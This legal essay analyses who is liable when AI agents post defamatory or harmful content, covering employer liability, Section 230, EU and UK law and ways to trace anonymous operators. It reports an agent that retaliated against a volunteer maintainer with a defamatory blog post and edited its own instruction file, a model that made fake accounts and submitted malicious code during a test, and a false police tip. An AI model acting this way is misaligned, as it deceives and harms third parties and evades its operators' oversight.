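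Treating the operator as the AI agent's employer removes most of these difficulties. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* argues that whoever deploys an AI agent should be liable for it in the same way, because otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. The essay cites the case of Air Canada, which refused a customer a discount that its chatbot had promised. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

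The comparison with staff is imperfect, however, because an employer answers for a wrong that the employee has committed, and in defamation that wrong includes fault. Software can't be at fault, so it commits no wrong for its operator to answer for. A court could get around this by asking whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable, and a campaign worker who invented a conviction certainly would. It is much less clear that this would work if the agent had accused a city councillor, who would have to prove actual malice. That standard concerns what somebody really knew, which is hard to establish from the knowledge of an imaginary worker.

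Fairness also seems a good reason to apply the employer rule to businesses first. An airline profits from its chatbot and can insure against its mistakes, while a volunteer who runs an agent on her laptop earns nothing from it and may lose her savings. Even for businesses, the rule helps only if the employer has money. Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. Unless such firms had to hold assets or insurance, a landlord might win his case against one and collect nothing.

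Strict liability is the most far-reaching option, but it goes too far for US law here. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. That limit applies at least to matters of public concern, which would probably include a fraud accusation in a campaign about rents. In England, a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation but doesn't normally have to prove that the publisher was careless. According to UK Human Rights Blog, no UK court had given judgment on AI-generated libel by November 2025, so nobody knows how this would apply to an agent.

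An operator who never looked is likely to be liable under all three rules. The choice of rule matters more for a careful operator. Suppose the campaigner does hold back posts that name people, and reads one about the landlord's conviction. She finds a real court record in his name and approves the post, but the convicted man is somebody else with the same name. She probably wasn't negligent. Under the employer rule, her liability depends on whether a sensible human worker would have made the same mistake. Under strict liability she pays damages anyway, so she has less reason to make checks that won't protect her in court. For individuals, negligence with a real duty to supervise gives a better incentive to check.

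### A false police tip and a set of fake accounts

Two incidents from July 2026 involved agents whose operators were always known. Both show how supervision fails in practice, though neither was a defamation case.

In the first case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Anthropic, which was both the model provider and the operator, disclosed on 9 October that its models had taken unintended actions on several real websites during tests and internal work (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

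The police had a known, well-funded company to hold responsible, but it responded only after it noticed the message. A person who never looks at her agent's posts may not find out what it did until a lawyer writes to her. If the tip had sent detectives after an innocent man, the delay would have done more damage than the original message, and a negligence claim could most easily be based on that delay.

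Two parties were responsible for the second incident. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. As the operator, it had decided to run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic, as the provider, is more responsible for the model's readiness to deceive a stranger, and it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October, about three months after the test.

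In the institute's analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. An operator such as the campaigner therefore can't assume that a well-meant instruction will be enough, or that an agent which gives the right answer about harm will act on it. The test was unusual, and newer Claude models attacked less, but the result weakens the defence "I told it to be polite and accurate", particularly for an operator who has heard about such failures.

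### Whose words they are under Section 230

The landlord might prefer to sue the platform, which has more money than the campaigner, but in the United States he would almost certainly lose. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the American version of intermediary immunity, a legal rule that shields a host from liability for what others post. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that came from "another information content provider". The Act defines that as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

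Liability therefore depends on who created the words. If the campaigner's agent posts the accusation on X, X didn't write it, so X keeps its immunity, just as it would if she had typed the post herself. This is true whether the source was the campaigner, her model provider or both.

The model provider is in a weaker position because its model composed the sentence. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said the law will be no defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content. Some have wondered whether a chatbot could count as a separate source, so that its maker would merely be passing on its words. Eugene Volokh objects that the injured person would then have no one to sue. Section 230's definition of a content provider also weighs against the idea, since it covers a "person or entity", which software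 is not.

Brown thinks the answer should depend on the details, including what the user did. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, says it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them. That argument might excuse the model provider if the campaigner had tricked the model into inventing a crime. It wouldn't excuse the provider if the instructions were harmless, because the campaigner wouldn't have bypassed any safeguards.

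Section 230 protects users as well as services, so the campaigner could argue that the accusation came from the model provider and that she only passed it on. But she set the goal, wrote the instructions and supplied the account, so she looks responsible at least "in part". None of the decisions above addresses her argument. If courts accepted it and also excused the provider, the landlord would be left with the gap that Volokh describes.

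Some platforms help produce the content they host. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to people on X with antisemitic remarks. X and xAI belong to the same group, so X could hardly have claimed that the remarks came from an unrelated third party. iLands falls somewhere in between, because it hosts its users' agents but also requires them to earn their keep. Courts have denied immunity for third-party content to companies that materially contribute to what makes the content unlawful. A general push to find work probably isn't enough to lose that immunity, but a platform that sent agents a checklist telling them to accuse landlords would likely lose it.

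### Knowledge in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content that a user stores with it if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. A host also loses protection from damages claims if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The Act doesn't require hosts to monitor everything in advance. The protection applies regardless of who or what composed the post, but not if the user was acting under the host's control, as the host's own agent would be.

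After the landlord complains, an American platform may leave the post up and remain immune under Section 230. A platform in the EU that does the same risks liability if the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination. "This is a lie" may not be enough, but an official certificate showing no convictions probably is. In the EU, the landlord can therefore get the post removed even if the campaigner ignores him.

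The European rule also gives platforms a reason to remove posts that may be true, since people sue more readily over a libel than over a removed post. A landlord who wants to hide real problems could have an agent send a plausible notice about every critical comment. A knowledge-based rule works only if platforms judge the evidence rather than the number of notices.

### Automated tools in the UK's Online Safety Act

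The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closest to an explicit rule for attributing an agent's posts. Its definition of user-generated content includes anything a user generates, uploads or shares with software or an automated tool that the user applies. The campaigner applied the tool when she set the agent running, so its posts count as hers, and the definition doesn't require her to have read them. A bot can also count as a user itself if it interacts with other users' content and the platform doesn't control it. In either case, the platform can't exclude an agent's posts from its duties just because no human wrote them.

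That doesn't make her pay the landlord. The Act places duties on platforms, and its illegal-content duties concern criminal offences, whereas ordinary defamation is a civil matter. The Act also doesn't cover emails, which rules out the iLands messages.

The Act's treatment of intent is more original. Many offences require a state of mind, so a platform that finds a threat has to judge whether the sender meant it. For a bot's post, the Act requires the platform to consider the intent of the person who may be assumed to control the bot or, if the platform knows who that is, the actual controller. Suppose the campaigner's agent threatens to burn down the landlord's house. A platform that knows nothing about her can assume that whoever controls the agent meant the threat, and treat the post as illegal. If it knows that she asked only for polite arguments about rents, it has less reason to infer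 criminal intent, even though the landlord reads the same words. It would then have to rely on its own ban on threats to remove the post.

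## Liability when nobody knows who runs the agent

The landlord could sue the campaigner because she ran her agent under her own name. But when an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, in February 2026, nobody would say for days who ran it. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and explained a good deal, but Shambaugh still had nobody to sue.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

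Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. He writes on The Shamblog that AI tools had brought its volunteers a surge of poor code, so they adopted a rule that a person must vouch for every contribution and show that they understand it. Golin (2026), who proposed on 23 February that another project copy Matplotlib's policy, quotes a version that also forbids posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now makes contributors responsible for anything AI helped them produce, and still bars agents from dealing with the project directly.

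The agent, MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because no person vouched for it. He had also reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. According to The Shamblog, the volunteers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

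The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information. In the post, it accused him of prejudice against AI and claimed he had rejected the code out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom". It also presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

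Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The regular activity is good evidence that software ran the account, but the operator could still have ordered the attack, since they could have sent the agent a message at any time.

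About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its post rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the dispute that quoted him saying things an AI had made up. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported the retraction, and The Shamblog describes how the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to blame for the false quotations and could press the site to correct them, but they could do neither for the post by the agent, MJ Rathbun.

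### The operator's statement

The anonymous operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find and fix bugs, and to blog about its work so they could follow along without getting messages. When it told them someone had mentioned it, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. Once complaints came in, they told the agent only that it should "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology to Shambaugh that began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

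The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which The Shamblog reproduces. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI bully it. Its "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Nothing in it called for an attack. Shambaugh was struck by how tame it was, because people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed.

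The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. In a lawsuit, this would probably hurt them more than anything in the file, because by then they knew the post had upset people and they could have taken it down.

### Shambaugh's odds, and whether the answer matters

Shambaugh weighed three explanations.

| Explanation | His odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
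| The agent acted on its own | 75% | It researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could, and it later apologised, which a troll would be unlikely to do |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time and waited six days to come forward |
| A person wrote it and posed as an AI | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

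The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md and the possibility that the agent made the file combative by editing it. Shambaugh suspects a mixture. His figures are one careful person's judgement, based partly on a statement nobody can check. 404 Media was more sceptical, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent".

Shambaugh doesn't think it matters much to victims whether a person ordered the attack. If someone did, that person could run a hundred agents and harass thousands of people, and if nobody did, software attacked a stranger who got in its way. Either way, the target faces the same post, which was easy to produce and is hard to trace. One reader of The Shamblog disagreed, arguing that if people don't distinguish between the two cases, someone who planned an attack can pass it off as an innocent error.

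The reader's objection matters more in court than in daily life. A public figure can't win a defamation suit by proving carelessness alone. An operator who orders a post they know to be false has acted with malice, but one who never looked at the post may only have been careless. The victim needs the operator's logs to find out which happened.

### Complaining to the host

If an agent with no known operator, rather than the campaigner's agent, had posted the false claim about the landlord's fraud conviction, the landlord's cheapest option would be to complain to the host. A European host has a legal reason to act on a well-documented complaint, but an American one can ignore it.

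Even a successful complaint may not achieve much. HIIG points out, about the attack on Shambaugh, that search engines may have indexed a post and journalists may have repeated it by the time a host removes it. The agent can also publish the accusation again elsewhere. If the operator runs the website from home, there is no separate host to complain to.

Removal can also destroy evidence. Public Citizen (2015), a consumer group, describes a lawsuit over two Twitter accounts that criticised a company's chief executive. One account had disappeared months before the company demanded its records, and Twitter had kept nothing that identified its owner. The landlord should therefore ask the host to preserve its records before asking it to remove anything. Shambaugh similarly asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account.

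### Suing "John Doe"

American courts let people sue an unidentified defendant, usually as "John Doe", and then demand records that might reveal who it is. The landlord would normally have to sue in a state court. Federal courts generally require a defamation plaintiff to show that the defendant comes from a different state, which, as Public Citizen notes, a plaintiff can't do when the defendant is anonymous.

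State courts have limited reach. *Who Should Be Liable for Online Anonymous Defamation?* (Perry and Zarsky, 2015) describes a carpet-cleaning business in Virginia that wanted to know who had criticised it on Yelp. The Virginia Supreme Court threw out its demand because Yelp is based in California. Identifying a user can be even harder in another country. When Perry and Zarsky wrote, Israel had no procedure for making a website or an internet provider identify an anonymous user.

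### The Dendrite and Cahill tests

A judge won't order a company to identify someone merely because another person has sued them. The best-known test comes from the Superior Court of New Jersey (2001). Dendrite, a company that served the drug industry, wanted to identify "xxplrr", who had written on a Yahoo message board that it was changing its accounting to boost its earnings. The court held that a plaintiff must do three things:

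1. Try to notify the anonymous person, including through a message on the same board, and allow time for an objection.
2. Identify the exact statements at issue.
3. Produce enough evidence on each element of the claim to support a ruling in the plaintiff's favour if nobody contradicts it.

If the plaintiff presents enough evidence to support its claim, the judge weighs the right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need to identify the speaker. The company Dendrite failed to get a poster's name because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

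The other leading test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). Someone calling himself "Proud Citizen" had written that a town councilman showed "obvious mental deterioration". The trial judge ordered the internet provider to name him because the councilman had sued in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, fearing that such a low standard would make people censor themselves. It required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to survive summary judgment, which disposes of claims too weak for trial. It kept Dendrite's requirement to notify the speaker but not the separate weighing of interests. Skadden's *Trends In Protection Of Anonymous Online* (2018) reports that many states have adopted some form of the two tests.

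The landlord should pass either test. Official records disprove the conviction, and two tenants cancelled their leases. Fault is harder for him to show, because he can't know how carefully a stranger set up an agent. The Delaware court anticipated this problem and required evidence only on matters within the plaintiff's control. A judge who followed Dendrite strictly might demand more, but the landlord could argue that anyone who checked the records would have found no conviction.

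Shambaugh would have a weaker case. Much of the attack is opinion about his motives, and in *Cahill* the court decided that no reasonable reader would take the insults as statements of fact. He might have a stronger claim over the invented details, if they were damaging enough.

In *Mobilisa v. Doe*, an Arizona case, the trial judge told an email service to notify an account holder. If an agent reads that inbox, its operator may never see the notice, and the agent may reply to it or even blog about it. A court could reasonably require notice through every available channel, including through the company that takes the operator's payments.

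### Following the records

A court order is useful only if somebody has the right records. In *Cahill*, the blog's owner supplied the network address behind the posts, and Comcast, the internet provider, could match it to a subscriber. An agent may leave more records than a person does, but each can fail to show who runs it.

| Record | Who has it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details and network addresses | The host of the post | The host deleted its logs, or the agent hid its address |
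| The subscriber's name | The internet provider or cloud company | The agent used a café's connection or a neighbour's, or the company is abroad |
| Payments and usage | The model provider | The landlord doesn't know which provider to ask, or the model runs at home |

Switching between several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, makes it harder for any of them to notice that a customer's agent is misbehaving, but it is less effective against a court order. If the operator used five providers, the landlord may have to approach all five, but each has its own payment records, and he needs only one to match the post to an account. Switching protects the operator mainly if the providers have deleted the text or the operator paid in a way that hides their name.

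If an operator runs an open-weight model at home, no model provider has records of its use. The agent still exposes a network address when it connects to the website where it posts, so an operator who doesn't hide the connection may be about as easy to find as Proud Citizen was. One who uses Tor, which hides a user's address, may leave nothing to trace.

Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer an agent runs on is "impossible". That is nearly true when the operator is careful or the victim has no lawyer, but it is too pessimistic for the many operators who take no precautions. Still, each additional step lowers the odds of finding the operator. A search with four steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only about 41% of the time, and the landlord pays his lawyer either way.

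### The responsibility gap

Even if the landlord finds the operator, the operator may say that nobody chose the words. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can fully predict or control it. The machine can't be blamed either, so it may cause harm for which nobody seems fairly responsible.

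HIIG's essay on the attack distinguishes responsibility for a particular harmful statement (content responsibility) from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce such statements (system responsibility). HIIG suggests that system responsibility may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would say.

Suppose an agent accused the landlord without anyone telling it to mention him. Under content responsibility, he must connect the operator to the sentence about his conviction. Under system responsibility, he can ask how the operator ran the agent, including what instructions it had, whether anyone read its posts and how quickly anyone could stop it. The operator made those decisions, even if they never saw the sentence.

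For most posts, the operator should be held liable first. The model's developer has much less say than the operator in what one customer's agent publishes, and OpenClaw's programmers have almost none. A comment under MJ Rathbun's name argued against blaming operators, saying they can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a line to its instructions. But they can also switch it off, and an operator who lacks the means to do so has chosen to run an agent they can't control.

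For the six days after the attack, the operator was responsible for both the system and the content, because they chose to leave the agent running and to keep the post up once they knew what it said.

System responsibility fills the philosophical gap fairly well, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that a victim can't enforce a duty against someone he can't find. Shambaugh calls for rules on AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability that platforms would have a duty to enforce. He hasn't set out the details, which could be worked out in several ways.

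### Suspending unattributed agents by default

A platform could suspend any agent whose operator doesn't identify themselves, at least confidentially, within a few days of a request. If nobody came forward, the agent would lose its audience without anyone having to prove a case in court. The Matplotlib project has a stricter rule that bars agents from taking part directly, even when their operators are known.

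The main objection is that platforms would also suspend people. About half of the accounts that a good detector flags may belong to humans, and the people who most need anonymity would find it hardest to clear themselves. The rule is safer if it requires stronger evidence than a detector's score, such as an account's statement that it is an agent. Fifty-nine hours of unbroken activity would also be strong evidence, although an operator could easily schedule a nightly pause.

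Suspension also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent published it within hours of the rejection, but suspending the agent would have mattered during the next six days.

### Making the host liable after notice

Perry and Zarsky compare whom a victim can sue in different jurisdictions. In the United States it is almost always only the speaker, in Israel it was in practice only the host, and in the EU it can be both. They prefer "residual indirect liability", under which the host becomes liable only if the victim can't reasonably reach the speaker. That would fit agents with unknown operators well, since a host could avoid liability by knowing who runs the agents it hosts.

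England already has a procedure for defamatory posts by unidentified authors. Under section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013, a website has a defence if it didn't write the post. It can lose this defence if the victim can't identify the author and the website doesn't deal properly with the complaint. The website must pass the complaint to the author and take the post down if the author doesn't reply within five days. An author who wants the post to stay up must give the website a name and address, which the website can withhold from the victim unless a court orders otherwise. An agent could supply a plausible false name, so the procedure would work better if someone checked the name.

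The objection to host liability is that hosts would remove too much. Suppose a host earns one cent from a post and would owe $50,000 if it lost a defamation suit over it. A host that considers only money should delete the post whenever its chance of losing such a suit exceeds one in five million. Perry and Zarsky cite a 1995 case in which a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous user's posts about a brokerage firm, the one later portrayed in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. At least some of the posts turned out to be true.

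A narrower rule would reduce this danger. It could apply only to factual accusations against a named person, require documents from the person who complains, and protect the host if any identifiable person takes responsibility for the post. The landlord could meet those conditions with an official certificate, but a company that merely disliked an anonymous review could not.

### Requiring registration or insurance

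A law could forbid running a public agent without registering it or insuring against the harm it might do. Unlike the other proposals, insurance could pay the person harmed even if the operator had no money. Insurers might charge more for agents that post accusations nobody has reviewed than for agents that post rainfall figures.

The people who cause the worst problems would be the least likely to register. Anyone can run free software on a home computer, so officials would have no opportunity to check for a certificate. An agent whose operator is unknown would almost always be uninsured too.

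In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by drivers whom nobody can trace. Hosts and model providers could partly solve the problem by paying into a similar fund for victims of agents whose operators are unknown. But fraud would be easier, because someone could have an agent defame him and then claim compensation, whereas a hit-and-run usually leaves injuries that a doctor can examine. A fund that paid only for documented losses, such as the cancelled leases, would be harder to cheat, though it would give Shambaugh little or nothing, since he has reported no financial loss.

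### Making model providers keep traceable records

The law could require model providers to keep records linking each text to a customer. The main objection is privacy, because most customers never run a public agent, and some tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that required telecom companies to store user data for up to two years, as Perry and Zarsky note.

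A provider could store a hash of each passage its model writes for an agent, along with the customer's account number, rather than keep everyone's conversations in readable form. Given a court order and the text of the accusation against the landlord, it could then check for a match. This would work even if the operator switched between providers, because the one whose model wrote the post would still have the hash. Changing a few words would prevent an exact match, so the method works best against careless operators who let their agents publish unedited text.

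A duty to identify who runs an agent fails completely when the operator runs an open-weight model at home. A strict duty might even push the worst operators towards those models, while everyone else would be left under surveillance.

### Presuming that the account holder is the operator

Suppose the records lead to a man who says his flatmate ran the agent. The landlord can't disprove this, because the evidence is on a computer he has never seen. A court could presume that the account holder ran the agent unless he shows otherwise. This is fair to the extent that the account holder can produce logs, payment records or the flatmate, and the landlord can't.

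The presumption would sometimes hold the wrong person liable. Thieves take over accounts, and a malicious operator could open one in a rival's name. Perry and Zarsky describe homeowners whom federal investigators accused of downloading child abuse images when somebody else had used their wireless connection. The presumption should therefore not apply to a person merely because the agent used their internet connection. It should require evidence that they opened the account or paid for the agent, and they should be able to rebut it by showing that someone else had control.

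This proposal is the easiest to add to existing law, but it doesn't help anyone find an operator. It is most useful when a search has turned up only one likely operator, who denies running the agent.

### Whether an operator deserves an author's anonymity

The New Jersey court borrowed its reasons for protecting anonymous authors from the Supreme Court. An author may fear retaliation from an employer or an official, worry about becoming an outcast, or simply want privacy. An operator can have any of these motives. The campaigner may fear her landlord as much when an agent writes for her as when she writes for herself. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt.

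Anonymity protects authors because the threat of exposure could silence them, and the public would lose what they wanted to say. An operator who has never read an agent's post did not set out to say what is in it, so the public loses much less if that threat makes the operator read the agent's posts or switch it off. The public may still lose something, since an agent can publish accurate rent figures that nobody has read beforehand, but an operator has little reason to fear a defamation suit over accurate figures.

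A judge can't apply this distinction at the outset, because it may still be unknown whether an agent wrote the post or whether the operator read it. The landlord should therefore have to meet the same notice and evidence requirements as he would against a human author. Otherwise, anyone could unmask a critic by claiming the critic is a bot.

Courts should consider the difference in Dendrite's final weighing of interests. The operator could tell the court anonymously, through a lawyer, whether they had read the accusation and stood by it. If so, they would deserve an author's protection and bear an author's responsibility for the words. If they said that the agent had acted alone, they would have a better defence against a claim of malice but a weaker claim to anonymity. If they said nothing, the judge would have to decide on the other evidence, since the agent may have read the notice and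 never passed it on.

Courts that follow *Cahill* do not separately weigh the speaker's interest in anonymity against the plaintiff's need to identify the speaker. Unless they add that step for agents, an operator who has forgotten about an agent will keep as much anonymity as a tenant who writes an unsigned leaflet about her landlord.
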